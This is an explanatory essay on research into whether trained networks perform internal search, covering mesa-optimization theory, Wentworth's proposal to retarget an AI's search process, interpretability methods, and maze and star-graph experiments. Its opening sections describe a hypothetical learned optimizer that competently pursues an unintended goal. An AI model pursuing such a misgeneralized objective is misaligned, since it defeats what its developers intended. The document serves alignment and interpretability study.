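# Using shortest-path and other simple search problems to study whether neural networks implement general search

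## The question, and the graph problems used to study it

Researchers who study learned search want to know whether a trained neural network solves a problem such as a maze by searching or by a method that takes less computation and gives the same answers. Search is a computation that considers several candidate actions, paths or plans and selects among them by how well they serve a goal. The alternative is usually a heuristic, a rule that guides or replaces search and is often but not always right. "At every fork, take the turning that points toward the exit" is a heuristic, and it solves many mazes without comparing routes. Researchers mostly use puzzles (mazes, small graphs, and later chess and the box-pushing game Sokoban) because computer scientists already know algorithms that solve them, which gives researchers something definite to look for inside the network.

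### Why people ask

The question interests people outside computer science mainly because an influential argument about advanced AI depends on it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of possible outputs, policies or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Because the definition concerns internal computation, good results alone can't settle whether a system meets it. The paper gives the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very reliably but runs no optimization; the person who designed it did the searching. Most networks are plausibly like the cap, in that training does the searching, by repeatedly adjusting the weights to reduce errors, and the finished network does none. But training could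 also produce a network that does search, which the paper calls a mesa-optimizer. Evan Hubinger later told the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimization is "notoriously difficult to define" and that the 2019 paper had settled on a very mechanistic definition.

The worry is that no programmer specifies the objective such a network would pursue. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors, in training mazes where every door happens to be red. It may learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and nothing in training distinguishes the two. In a new maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent that seeks red things would navigate competently to the furniture. An agent that had only memorized turns would more likely get lost.

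Why would training produce search at all? One of their arguments is about compression. A turn-by-turn list for a long maze takes a lot of space to write down, while a general procedure for solving any maze is short. A training process with a strong enough preference for simple solutions might therefore arrive at the general procedure even if it only ever saw one maze. Another is about variety, and comes with a small model. Measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Let *P* be the bits that training can spend, *N* the number of situations that each need their own policy, *x* the bits of search the network performs when it runs, and *f(x)* what training must spend to build a network capable of that. Each situation then receives

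(*P* − *f(x)*) / *N* + *x*

and the model assumes that training picks the *x* that makes this largest. For a smooth, increasingly steep *f*, and as long as the budget *P* allows, the maximum lies where *f′(x)* = *N*: it pays to build more search into the network until one further bit of it costs *N* bits of training. So the more varied the task, the more search is worth. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, and they also give a consideration on the other side. If training penalizes running time, it should favor heuristics worked out in advance.

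Some later proposals for aligning AI (getting it to pursue what its makers intend) assume that the AI contains a search process. John Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, suggested finding a system's internal search process and rewiring it to aim at a goal that people choose. The plan requires the system to have developed a general-purpose search process, one that works for any goal it is given. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted this in the comments. He argued that search takes more computation than heuristics do, and that a model limited to 10^15 operations cannot compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then whatever produced those candidates has already done most of the work of finding a good plan. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a post from a research training program, raises the related doubt that a network may contain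 no search module distinguishable from the rest of it.

### Three ways to search a graph

A graph is a set of nodes, with edges joining some pairs of them. Two nodes joined by an edge are neighbors. A path is a sequence of nodes in which each node after the first is a neighbor of the one before it. The length of a path is the number of edges it uses, and a shortest path between two nodes is one with the fewest edges. A cycle is a path that returns to its start without reusing an edge. A tree is a connected graph without cycles, so there is exactly one path without backtracking between any two of its nodes.

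A maze is a graph whose nodes are the open cells and whose edges join cells that one can step between. Here is one with eight cells in two rows. The lines mark open connections, so walls separate B from F and C from G.

```
A --- B --- C --- D
|                 |
E --- F --- G --- H
```

Suppose the start is B and the goal is H, and that every algorithm breaks ties alphabetically.

*Breadth-first search* works outward in rounds, visiting the start, then all the start's neighbors, then all of their unvisited neighbors, and so on until it reaches the goal. Because it visits every cell at one distance before any cell farther away, the first path it finds to the goal is a shortest one.

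*Depth-first search* follows one branch until it gets stuck, and only then backs up. In this maze it turns left at B, because A comes before C, and never has to back up.

*A\** (pronounced "A-star"), which Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968, uses a heuristic to guide its search. For each cell it could visit next, it adds the number of steps from the start to that cell to an estimate of the steps remaining, then visits the cell with the lowest total. A common estimate in a grid is the number of rows plus the number of columns to the goal, ignoring walls. From B, cell A scores 1 + 4 = 5 and cell C scores 1 + 2 = 3, so A\* goes to C, then to D (2 + 1 = 3), then to H (3 + 0 = 3). Because this estimate never exceeds the true distance, A\* always returns a shortest path.

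| Algorithm | Cells visited, in order | Count | Length of the path found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first | B, A, C, E, D, F, H | 7 | 3 |
| Depth-first | B, A, E, F, G, H | 6 | 5 |
| A\* | B, C, D, H | 4 | 3 |

Closing the connection between G and H turns the maze into a tree, where a pure heuristic can look very good. One such rule is "from B, step to whichever neighbor lies nearer the goal, ignoring walls, then follow the corridor". It is right when the goal is A, C, D, E or H, and has an even chance of being right for F. It always fails for G, because C is next to G on the grid but the only route to G starts through A. A test using only the first five goals would give the rule a perfect score, the same as A\*. When the goal is G, A\* also tries C first, but it keeps A on its list of cells to visit, so it comes back and finds the route after visiting seven cells.

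In his reply to Shah, Wentworth used A\* to argue that search and heuristics are compatible. He pointed out that dropping the rule against crossing walls in a maze gives a heuristic estimate of distance that works for any start and goal. This seems right about A\*, but it leaves open whether training would find anything similar.

### What a network can compute in one pass

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or word pieces in a language model and names of cells in a maze model. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. In every layer, components called attention heads copy information between positions in the sequence, and a small sub-network then processes each position separately. Both add their results to a running total at each position, called the residual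 stream. After the last layer, the network uses the numbers at the final position to score every possible next token. One run from input to output is a forward pass, and the intermediate numbers are the network's activations. To write a whole route, the transformer repeats the forward pass, adding each chosen token to its input before the next run. A conventional chess engine instead uses classical search, building an explicit tree of moves and replies. On AXRP's *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), the researcher Erik Jenner described asking how a network can play chess well with a single forward pass per move.

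The number of layers matters because information travels only upward through them. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) concludes from this that a transformer faces "a hard cap on the number of serial steps" behind each prediction. The cap applies only to steps that must happen one after another, and the total amount of work can be much larger. In the example above, breadth-first search visited seven cells in only three rounds, and all the visits within a round could happen at once. A transformer that completed one round per layer would need three layers to reach H from B, and thirty layers for a path of thirty steps. A network with fewer layers than steps has to cover several steps at once, for example by treating a whole corridor between two forks as a single move. Each layer also has its own weights, so if a routine has to run six times, training has to build it in six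 separate places.

A recurrent network has less of this problem, or none. It keeps an internal state and applies the same weights to it repeatedly, so it can run one learned routine as many times as it has steps. Hubinger and colleagues listed this ability to store intermediate results among the features that make learned search more likely. *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023) mentions a recurrent network trained on pictures of mazes that seems to work by filling in dead ends, discarding at each step every cell with only one remaining neighbor, except the start and the goal. On the eight-cell tree, with B as the start and H as the goal, that rule removes G, then F, then E, then A, leaving only the path.

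### Three tools for looking inside

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's activations. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023) took the activations at the last token before the network begins its route and trained four probes for each cell of the maze, one per direction. Each probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, and a total above 0.5 means it predicts a wall in that direction. A six-by-six maze requires 144 probes per layer, and in their larger model the probes could reconstruct the maze from that one token. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. The probe may also be detecting something other than what it was trained to predict. NicholasKees and janus give the example of a probe for "king safety" in a chess network,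 which might be detecting the number of pieces on the board.

*Ablation* means switching off part of a network, for instance by setting the output of one attention head to zero, and checking what the network can no longer do. Ivanitskiy and colleagues found a head in their maze model that attends mostly to cells one open step from the current position. They had only correlational evidence for the head's role, and named ablations as the way to establish a causal one. The obvious ablation is to remove that head and see whether the routes start to run through walls.

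*Activation patching* is more selective. The researcher runs the network on two inputs that differ in one respect, copies an activation from the first run into the second, and checks whether the output changes. In the eight-cell tree, the correct step is to C when the goal is H and to A when the goal is G. If copying one activation from the H run into the G run changes the network's answer from A to C, the choice depends on information in that activation. Sheshadri, Levoso and colleagues (2023) did this in *Interpreting Planning in Transformers* with a six-layer transformer trained to find paths in trees, keeping the tree the same and swapping the goal. Patching the goal's own position had a large effect at the first layer and little effect afterwards, so they infer that an attention head had by then copied the goal to other positions.

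Even patching has limits. NicholasKees and janus warn that facts inside a network are entangled, and it is often unclear how to change one without disturbing many others.

### From "Searching for Search" to the maze project

*Searching for Search* appeared in November 2022, written by two people then at the AI safety company Conjecture, who call it "a loosely structured collection of thoughts and confusions". They started from the 2019 definition but could not say exactly what search was. A\* clearly counts and evolution by natural selection perhaps does, but people solving problems often work on constraints or subproblems without listing candidate solutions. They suggested, among other things, training transformers on "searchy" data such as mazes or chess games and examining the models' internals. A later post, *searching for searching for search*, drafted mostly in 2022 and published in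 February 2024, calls the research direction conceptually fraught, perhaps too much so to be worth pursuing.

Michael Ivanitskiy, who had worked with both authors at Conjecture, took up the maze suggestion as a research lead at AI Safety Camp, a program that forms teams for research projects. On his project page, *Understanding Search in Transformers*, he says the aim is to find, understand and re-target the search process inside transformers. His team set out its plan in May 2023 in *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models*.

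The team first had to turn a maze into a sequence of tokens. Each cell has its own token, such as (0,0). The sequence begins with a list of all the connections in the maze, in random order, and a wall is simply a connection missing from the list. The start, the goal and, in training, the correct path, cell by cell, come next, with special marker tokens between the parts. The sample maze in the plan is a six-by-six grid with 35 connections. Its goal, (3,2), would be five steps from its start, (0,0), if there were no walls, but the correct path takes 23. The network receives no picture and no numerical coordinates, so it has to learn from the training examples that (0,0) and (0,1) are related. In *A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets*, Ivanitskiy, Shah and colleagues (2023) released the software that makes these mazes and computes the target paths with A\*.

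Other groups encode mazes differently. *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* (2024) reuses the project's generation method but represents each cell as one token. For a second set of mazes, it uses two tokens per cell, one for each coordinate. *Loopholing All the Way* (2026) writes out a 20-by-20 grid row by row, so the cell below any given cell comes twenty places later in the sequence.

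The maze team described three possible outcomes before they had results. The network might memorize every maze, which they thought uninteresting and planned to correct through training if it happened. It might learn heuristics without search, such as stored solutions to patterns that recur across mazes. In that case it could still hold an internal map of the maze, or do something close enough to search to show that the word is ambiguous. Or it might learn to search, by which they meant explicitly considering possible later steps while choosing the next one. They expected a network that searched to handle unfamiliar mazes better than one that relied on memorized patterns, but warned that a sophisticated internal search could be hard to distinguish from a crude heuristic good enough for mazes. Search interested them most, though they allowed that a transformer this small might not be capable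 of it.

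## Stating what would count as general search

Wentworth had already found in August 2022 that readers of his proposal to rewire an AI's search process meant very different things by "search". Many of the skeptics pictured what he calls "babble and prune", which means generating complete candidate plans, throwing out the bad ones and repeating. He answered five days later with *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), which defines general-purpose search by its inputs and outputs.

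On this definition, a general-purpose search process takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. The definition doesn't specify how the process finds the plan. Evaluating consequences matters only for testing whether the plan, when tried, meets the goal. The process doesn't have to solve every possible problem, which would be computationally infeasible. It covers only planning, so gathering information and carrying out the plan are separate abilities.

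### Planning without listing whole plans

Wentworth's example is a trip to the grocery store. The calendar is nearly full, so a sensible person looks there first. Frozen food has to go straight home, which favors a slot at the end of the day. There are a dozen stores around town, so location hardly restricts the plan, and the person can leave it until last and pick a store close to the previous appointment. Each constraint rules out many plans before the person has considered any complete plan. With made-up numbers, twelve stores and fifty half-hour slots give 600 combinations. If only three slots are free, 36 combinations remain, and if only one of those slots comes just before going home, 12 remain.

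He argues that standard algorithms work in a similar way. When A\* looks for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, it solves smaller problems, such as getting from Los Angeles to Sacramento, and uses a heuristic to decide which to work on next. It does not generate complete routes and compare them.

Efficient search needs heuristics, and heuristics are specialized (straight-line distance doesn't help with moderating an online debate), so it is unclear how any search process could be general. Wentworth's answer is partly that there are general methods for producing heuristics. The best understood is relaxation, which means dropping most of a problem's constraints, solving the easy problem that remains, and using its solution to guide work on the full one. Ignoring the walls relaxes a maze, and looking only at the calendar relaxes the grocery problem. Wentworth also argues that heuristics tend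 to depend on the environment and much less on the goal. Someone with very little free time should check the calendar first whether they are planning a meeting, a vacation or a trip to the movies.

Wentworth also expects a search process to store solutions to subproblems that keep coming up. If he is right, finding some memorized answers inside a network is not evidence that the network doesn't search.

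### Changing the goal

A search process is retargetable if someone can replace its goal and the rest still works. A\* is retargetable because it accepts any start and goal in a graph. Wentworth thinks retargetability is useful to the process itself, because a planner that breaks a problem into parts can run the same routine on each part with a different goal. NicholasKees and janus similarly argue that even a system trained for one fixed target benefits from keeping the target separate from the search, if it sets smaller targets along the way.

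The proposal in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* depends on this property. Researchers would find the AI's search process and its internal concept of what they want it to pursue, then connect the two. This assumes that the AI has both a retargetable search process and a suitable concept. Wentworth guesses that the AI is more likely to have a suitable concept of "what the user intends" than of "human values". If both assumptions held, it would no longer matter whether training had instilled the wrong goal, as with the agent that learned to seek red things. People would still have to choose the right goal, and Wentworth doesn't think the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, where a small error could be disastrous. Retargeting the search is still the last step in *The Plan* (2025), his year-end research update.

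Shah objected that changing the goal of an A\* search isn't enough, because its heuristic may have been built for the old goal. Another commenter on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* gave the example of Stockfish, a chess engine that gets much of its speed from heuristics specialized for winning. Someone who wanted it to maximize the number of pawns it ever holds would have to replace those heuristics and recompute its endgame tables. Wentworth again pointed to relaxation, replying that a system that can generate heuristics can generate new ones for the new goal.

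Shah then distinguished two designs. In the first, a system sets itself subgoals and calls a search routine on each. In the second, the whole system is one search for a fixed goal, and Shah saw no reason why training would keep its heuristics independent of that goal. Wentworth had the first design in mind, and he would replace only the outermost goal, leaving the system free to set its own subgoals. Shah accepted that a network could be built this way and saw no strong reason for the proposal to fail on it, but he still expected real systems to be more tuned to what they were trained on. For anyone examining a network, it therefore matters whether the goal can be separated from the heuristics, as well as whether the network searches.

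### Whether training would produce it

Wentworth expects search mainly because of a version of the 2019 compression argument that also explains why training would favor compact methods. A large network has more parameters (adjustable numbers) than it needs. A method that uses few of them leaves the rest free to vary, so a larger share of all possible settings implements that method, and training is more likely to find one of them. If each parameter could take ten values, a method that needed three fewer parameters would have a thousand times as many settings. Varied training problems require generality, and a few general parts use fewer parameters than many specialized ones. Thane Ruthenis added in the comments on Wentworth's post that the world itself also favors generality, because agents keep meeting situations for which they cannot have memorized a response. Wentworth agreed that he had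 missed this.

Ivan Vendrov had just argued the opposite in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022). Gradient descent is the standard way of adjusting a network's parameters in training. Vendrov thinks the preference for short programs is mostly a human one, because a programmer's time costs more than a computer's. Bogosort, which shuffles a list until it happens to be in order, is one of the shortest sorting programs but very slow. Gradient descent has to work within fixed limits on computation and memory. His illustrative figures are 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes for intermediate results. Any search has to fit within these limits, and the same computation might be more useful for running a better set of heuristics.

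Vendrov also disputed the claim about parameters. He argued that training favors small parameter values, which is different from favoring short descriptions. If trained networks really used only a few of their parameters, he said, engineers should be able to shrink a model like GPT-3 ten- or a hundredfold, but in practice they managed only about twofold before performance dropped sharply. Lucius Bushnaq replied that even if only half the directions were free, the region of good settings would be very large. He added that a free direction may combine many parameters, so deleting individual parameters may be a poor way to find it. Bushnaq also had some unpublished mathematics suggesting that small values and short descriptions might be nearly equivalent, and Vendrov said this would be a crux for him.

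Vendrov called the existence of general methods for producing heuristics "a strong argument" for expecting something like A\* inside trained networks, and said the post had moved him substantially toward that view. He accepted the argument from subproblems only for recurrent networks, which can reuse a routine in a way that transformers can't.

His original post also made an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes. Where no shortcut is available, search needs few or no extra resources, so a preference for simplicity could be enough to favor it. Both men expected that search might appear in mazes, so finding it there would do little to show which of them is right. Finding only heuristics in a network large enough to search would be harder for Wentworth to explain.

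It also matters whether training can reach a search process in small steps. One commenter on *The Plan* gave a rough estimate, which he said he had not worked out properly. If a solution has 1,000 parts and does nothing useful until all of them are in place, gradient descent would need on the order of *e*^(1000*c*) steps to find it, where *c* is a constant that depends on the training method. If the solution can be learned in useful pieces of at most 50 parts, the figure is nearer *e*^(50*c*). The comment is about learning in general, but it also applies to search. A routine for proposing moves is of little use without one for evaluating them, so each would probably have to begin as a heuristic that helped on its own. *searching for searching for search* describes a similar process, in which heuristics build up into better approximations of search.

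The disagreement continues. *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* (2026) argues that language models have become very capable without looking much like optimizers, and attributes this to a huge collection of short routines that combine well. Several commenters replied that a chain of such routines may behave quite differently from any one of them.

### Trouble with the definition

Oliver Sourbut, commenting on Wentworth's post, noted that the definition seems to include matrix inversion. For example, a formula that inverts a matrix can find the straight line that best fits almost any set of points without considering any other line. Vendrov raised the same objection about Gauss-Jordan elimination, a standard routine for solving systems of equations. A commenter under *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* thought that even a lookup table would qualify. The reply was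 that search has to be general, which excludes methods specific to a small number of problems. This rules out small tables, but whether it rules out the line-fitting formula depends on what "fairly broad" means.

Sourbut would reserve the word "search" for algorithms that propose options and evaluate them. But he noted that a practiced thinker may propose one method, judge that it will work and stop there. Counting the options considered is therefore an unreliable test. A better test is whether the process would have considered another option if the first had looked bad.

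Alex Turner suggested calling Wentworth's concept "general-purpose planning", since it takes a goal and returns a plan, though he then worried that "planning" also has misleading associations. Wentworth wanted to keep the association with algorithms like A\*, because they don't list whole plans either. Turner's term seems to fit better, because search in the ordinary sense requires comparing alternatives, which Wentworth's definition doesn't.

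A researcher who requires a network to consider candidates before calling its computation search may still look for the wrong kind, because the candidates may be constraints on a plan rather than plans. NicholasKees and janus give the example of a chess player who looks for threats, since any successful plan has to deal with them. A probe for candidate moves could find nothing in a network that worked this way, and that would show only that the network didn't hold candidates in the form the researcher tested for.

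*searching for searching for search* tries to define search broadly enough to cover all of this. It describes search as a process that starts with sets of options (actions, outcomes or points in between), repeatedly turns them into new sets, and ends by choosing one action. The post calls this definition "useless" as a guide to what to look for in a network, and recommends looking for the component steps, such as generating, evaluating or eliminating options. The line between search and rule-following is also blurry. A thermostat is the usual example of a device that follows a rule, but one could describe it as choosing between "up" and "down".

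Tests of only a network's outputs have a different weakness, because a network can pass them without searching. The eight-cell maze has 56 possible pairs of different start and goal cells, so a table of 56 routes would handle every one. The table would look retargetable as long as the walls stayed in place. A six-by-six grid allows about 33 trillion different mazes without loops, so a network that reliably solves new ones can't be looking up stored routes, but it could still be using a heuristic.

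### Five claims and the evidence each needs

Asking only whether a network searches can therefore cause confusion, so it is more useful to separate five claims of increasing strength. The table applies them to the eight-cell maze with the connection between G and H closed. A network at B has to reach G, and the correct first step is to A, although C is nearer the goal.

| Claim | What the network does at B | Evidence needed |
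|---|---|---|
| Memorized answer | Repeats "A" because it saw this maze in training | Good results on training mazes, poor results on new ones |
| Heuristic | Steps to C, because C is nearer to G | Success on new mazes where the rule works, and the predicted errors where it doesn't |
| Look-ahead along one line | Represents E, F and G before it steps to A | Changing the internal record of those later steps changes the first step |
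| Comparison of alternatives | Represents the branch through C as well, and rejects it | Making the preferred branch look worse inside the network makes it take the other |
| Search that accepts new kinds of goal | Also plans a route when told to visit D before G | Success on kinds of goal absent from training, through the same internal parts |

Good results on new mazes rule out little besides memorized answers. To rule out a heuristic, a researcher has to guess what it is and build mazes where it gives the wrong answer. This method can't rule out every heuristic, because there may always be one that nobody has thought of.

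Claims that a network does look-ahead, or anything stronger, need evidence from interventions on its internals, because successfully probing for information doesn't show that the network uses it.

A network can look ahead, using later steps to choose the first one, without comparing alternatives. For example, it could start at G and trace the corridor back through F, E and A to B, with no branch to consider on the way. The intervention in the fourth row turns Sourbut's test into an experiment by spoiling the network's first proposal and checking whether it switches to another.

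The last claim is about *kinds* of goal. If a network that has learned to reach 35 of the 36 cells in a grid can also reach the last one, it has handled a new goal of a familiar kind. Visiting two cells in order, or avoiding a cell, would be a new kind of goal. A network could still succeed at these by using separate machinery for each kind, so the evidence has to include the network's internal parts. Wentworth's alignment proposal also requires that people be able to find the goal and replace it.

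A single network may also do several of these things, for example by memorizing common patterns and comparing alternatives only when no memorized pattern applies.

### A network that fills in dead ends

In February 2023 a researcher at FAR AI, an AI safety organization, wanted an example of a mesa-optimizer to study and trained a recurrent network on mazes. The network's design, which keeps a copy of the maze available throughout, came from *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal and Emam, 2022). Bansal and Emam had trained such a network on 9-by-9 mazes and found that it could solve 201-by-201 mazes if it ran for longer.

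The FAR AI network received a picture of a maze and had to produce a second picture with the path in white and everything else in black. During training it ran for a random number of rounds before it was scored, which rewarded methods that reach an answer quickly. The researcher trained it on 9-by-9 mazes, then gave it a 33-by-33 one and plotted its output after each of 40 rounds.

The plots suggested a simple procedure. The network first marks the start and goal as path and the obvious dead ends as not path, and both kinds of mark then spread along the corridors. At a junction, the spreading stops until marks have arrived from all branches but one. If any of them is a path mark, the junction becomes path. Otherwise it becomes a dead end, and the marking continues into the remaining branch. This is dead-end filling, which the maze team mentioned in its plan, though the researcher learned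 the name only later.

*The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) explains why the method works in a maze without loops. A dead end that is neither the start nor the goal can't lie on the path, because a route that entered it would have to turn back. Every cell off the path eventually becomes a dead end.

The method fails on mazes with loops. With the connection between G and H open, the eight-cell maze is a ring in which every cell has two neighbors. The ring has no dead ends to fill, so the method removes nothing. For a route from B to H, it returns all eight cells, which contain both the three-step route and the five-step one.

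Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, tested Bansal and Emam's own network, which has the same design but was trained separately. Its output matched that of dead-end filling on 98.8% of 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops. In mazes with loops, its accuracy fell quickly and the loops stayed in its answers, as they do with dead-end filling. These shared errors are better evidence that the network fills dead ends than shared successes are, since any correct method gives the right path in a loop-free maze.

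However, every training maze started in a dead end. When Knutson and colleagues allowed starts with several open neighbors, accuracy on 9-by-9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%. Dead-end filling would have solved all of these mazes, so they conclude that the network learned the method only approximately. When even a small fraction of the training mazes had loops, results on mazes with loops improved dramatically. They suspect that the retrained networks use another algorithm but couldn't identify it.

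Here is how the network compares with A\* on the five claims.

| Claim | Dead-end-filling network | A\* |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized answer | No, it solves mazes much larger than those it trained on | No |
| Heuristic | Yes, a rule that is exact without loops and fails with them | Yes, but only to decide what to explore next |
| Look-ahead along one line | Partly, since whether A stays depends on what lies beyond A | Yes, it extends routes step by step |
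| Comparison of alternatives | No, when two routes are open it keeps both | Yes, it ranks unfinished routes by estimated length |
| Search that accepts new kinds of goal | No, it only connects two marked cells | Yes, if someone first restates the goal as a path problem |

The look-ahead entry is the least secure, because the FAR AI evidence is pictures of the output. A causal test would be to change the mark on one cell halfway through and check whether the corridor behind it also changes.

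The FAR AI researcher called the network "technically a learned optimizer", since it can connect any two points, but judged its range of goals too limited to be useful for studying more capable mesa-optimizers. Even the qualified label seems generous, because the 2019 definition requires searching through options for ones that score well on an internal objective, and dead-end filling doesn't score anything. Wentworth's definition is easier to satisfy. The network can handle any start and any goal, so whether it qualifies depends only on whether all the pairs of cells in a maze make up a "fairly broad range".

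A\* satisfies these claims much better, though it needs help with the last one. Suppose the task is to pick up a key at F and then go to H. A\* can solve this unchanged if each node represents both a cell and whether the traveler has the key, which makes 16 nodes instead of 8. The distance estimate that ignores walls still works, because fetching the key never makes the trip shorter. But a person had to design the 16-node graph. A network that handled unfamiliar goals on its own would have to learn to translate each goal into a graph as well as to search it.

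## Choosing a search task that shortcuts cannot solve

If a network's training mazes contain no loops, it can solve them by filling in dead ends, without comparing any routes. Researchers who want to study search therefore have to design tasks without shortcuts, which are features of the training data that let a network answer correctly without solving the intended problem. Seemingly minor choices, such as the order of the edges in the input, can determine whether a network learns anything resembling search.

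### Which graph, and which answers to accept

A maze without cycles has only one path between any two cells, so asking for the shortest adds nothing. Cycles create alternative paths, which makes the scoring rule matter. When the eight-cell maze is a ring, both first steps from B lead to H, so a network that picks one at random scores 100% if any path counts. If only the shortest path counts, the network has to step to C, which requires distinguishing a three-step route from a five-step one.

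Another option is to use one-way edges. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) uses directed acyclic graphs, in which every edge has a direction and no route leads back to where it started. The network can't undo a wrong turn in such a graph, so it has to work out which neighbors can still reach the goal. Any neighbor that can is accepted as correct, so the task tests whether a network can find a path, but not whether it can find the shortest one.

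Node names can also provide a shortcut. If maze cells are named by their coordinates, such as (3,2), a network can learn to step toward the goal's coordinates without searching. Saparov and colleagues number their nodes at random, which rules out any heuristic based on distance.

### The star graph

The designer must also decide whether to ask for the whole path or only the next node. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, showed how training a network to write the whole path can go wrong. Their star graph has a start node in the center and several arms of equal length, one of which ends at the goal. Here is a small star graph whose start node is 7.

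```
      +--> 3 --> 9 --> 1
      |
7 ----+--> 5 --> 2 --> 8
      |
      +--> 6 --> 4 --> 0
```

The network reads the nine edges in random order, followed by the start and the goal. If the goal is 8, it should output the path 7, 5, 2, 8. The only choice is at the start, where three edges lead outward.

Language models normally learn to predict each token from the correct tokens before it, a method called teacher forcing. When the network learns to write 2, the 5 is already in its input, so it only has to find the edge that begins with 5 and copy the other end. It can get 8 from 2 the same way. Copying doesn't help with the step from 7, because three edges begin with 7. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this copying shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues from his trainer.

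They trained a small transformer, the pretrained GPT-2 Large and a recurrent network called Mamba, using 200,000 examples for each kind of star. On stars with five arms of four nodes each, the three networks got between 19.1% and 20.2% of new paths right, about what picking an arm at random would achieve. With two arms of that length, they got just under 50%. To check that the networks were copying, the researchers supplied a random first node and let them continue. On stars with up to ten arms, the networks followed the supplied arm to its end at least 95.9% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

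The same three networks all scored above 99% on the five-arm star when they had to write the path backward, which involves no choice because only one edge leads into each node of an arm. In another experiment, Bachmann and Nagarajan hid the correct earlier nodes during training, which made copying impossible. GPT-2 Large then reached 99.0% on the same star when writing the path forward, though the two smaller networks scored zero. GPT-2 Large learned the later nodes of the path first, so it had probably worked out the path backward internally.

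Later work has reproduced the failure. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), a next-token network gets only about one in five paths right on a five-arm star. Several diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens and need not go from left to right, get nearly all of them right. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that networks trained to predict several tokens at once also solve the star. It introduces a binary-tree task in which the nodes already written don't determine the next one. A designer who wants the network to write whole paths can use such a tree, because the network has to make a new choice at each step.

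### Why the first step is hard to learn

Asking only for the first node prevents copying, but it doesn't make the star any easier. When Bachmann and Nagarajan tried this with GPT-2 Large, it still got only 18.9% right with five arms, so copying doesn't block learning directly. They argue that copying supplies every other node in the answer, which leaves only the first node to learn from, and the network gets that node right only if it traces the whole arm correctly. If each of four steps could use any of ten internal routines, for example, there would be 10,000 combinations, and training would reward only the correct one. They add that the problem becomes much easier if a network already tends to repeat one routine at every step, which would leave ten possibilities in this example.

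*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) confirmed that next-token training fails on the original task but found several small changes that make it learnable. Training works if the arms have different lengths, or if the training goal is sometimes placed partway along an arm. Training on certain trees and then testing on stars also works, even though training directly on stars doesn't. Copying remains possible after some of these changes, so preventing it can't be essential. Frydenlund argues that the changes all work because they give the network smaller versions of the same problem, so it can learn to trace one step before it has to trace four. The experiments used small graphs, and every method stopped working as the arms grew longer or more numerous.

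One of Frydenlund's negative results casts doubt on what the star graph measures. Some networks first had to write out a list pairing each arm's first node with its last. They learned to pick the correct first node but not to find the matching last one, and only 4 of 80 runs solved the task. Following a chain of edges was apparently harder than choosing between arms. Frydenlund also warns against treating graph search as a stand-in for search in general.

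This doubt seems justified. In a star graph, the path back from the goal never forks, so a network can solve the task by looking ahead along a single line. Success on star graphs is therefore not evidence that the network compares alternative paths.

Mixing arm lengths also changes what the experiment tests. If short arms are included, it tests whether a network can learn to carry out the search with the help of easier examples. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tests whether a network can discover the method without that help, by training on one arm length at a time and asking only for the first node. A small transformer trained from scratch succeeded when each arm had three nodes, as in the star above, and failed with four. The paper contrasts this result with the complete failure that Bachmann and Nagarajan reported in 2024, but the shortest arms in their experiments had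 four nodes, so the two sets of results agree for small networks.

### Edge order and repeated examples

If the input lists each arm's edges together and in order, a model can find the correct first step from the position of the goal. The middle arm of the star above would read "7 5, 5 2, 2 8", and the correct first step would always be three names before the goal. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, measured how much this helps. With the arms kept intact and the question placed before the graph, all 11 training runs succeeded for every number of arms from two to five, but none succeeded with all the edges shuffled.

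Shuffling the edges also causes a difficulty unrelated to planning. In a standard language model, each position can attend only to earlier positions, so the network needs different rules depending on which of two connected edges comes first. Saparov and colleagues avoided this by letting every position attend to every other.

A network can also fit a fixed training set through accidental associations between node names, without using the goal properly, if the same graph rarely appears with different goals. Bachmann and Nagarajan drew names from 100 possibilities, which allows about 1.4 × 10^18 different problems on a two-arm star with nine nodes, so a set of 200,000 examples will almost never include the same graph with two different goals. Frydenlund saw this kind of overfitting in 2024 and reduced it by adding copies of each graph with a different goal. The 2025 experiments generated new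 examples throughout training instead. When Frydenlund returned to the original settings, including the fixed set, moving the training goal along the arm worked in only 3 of 20 runs.

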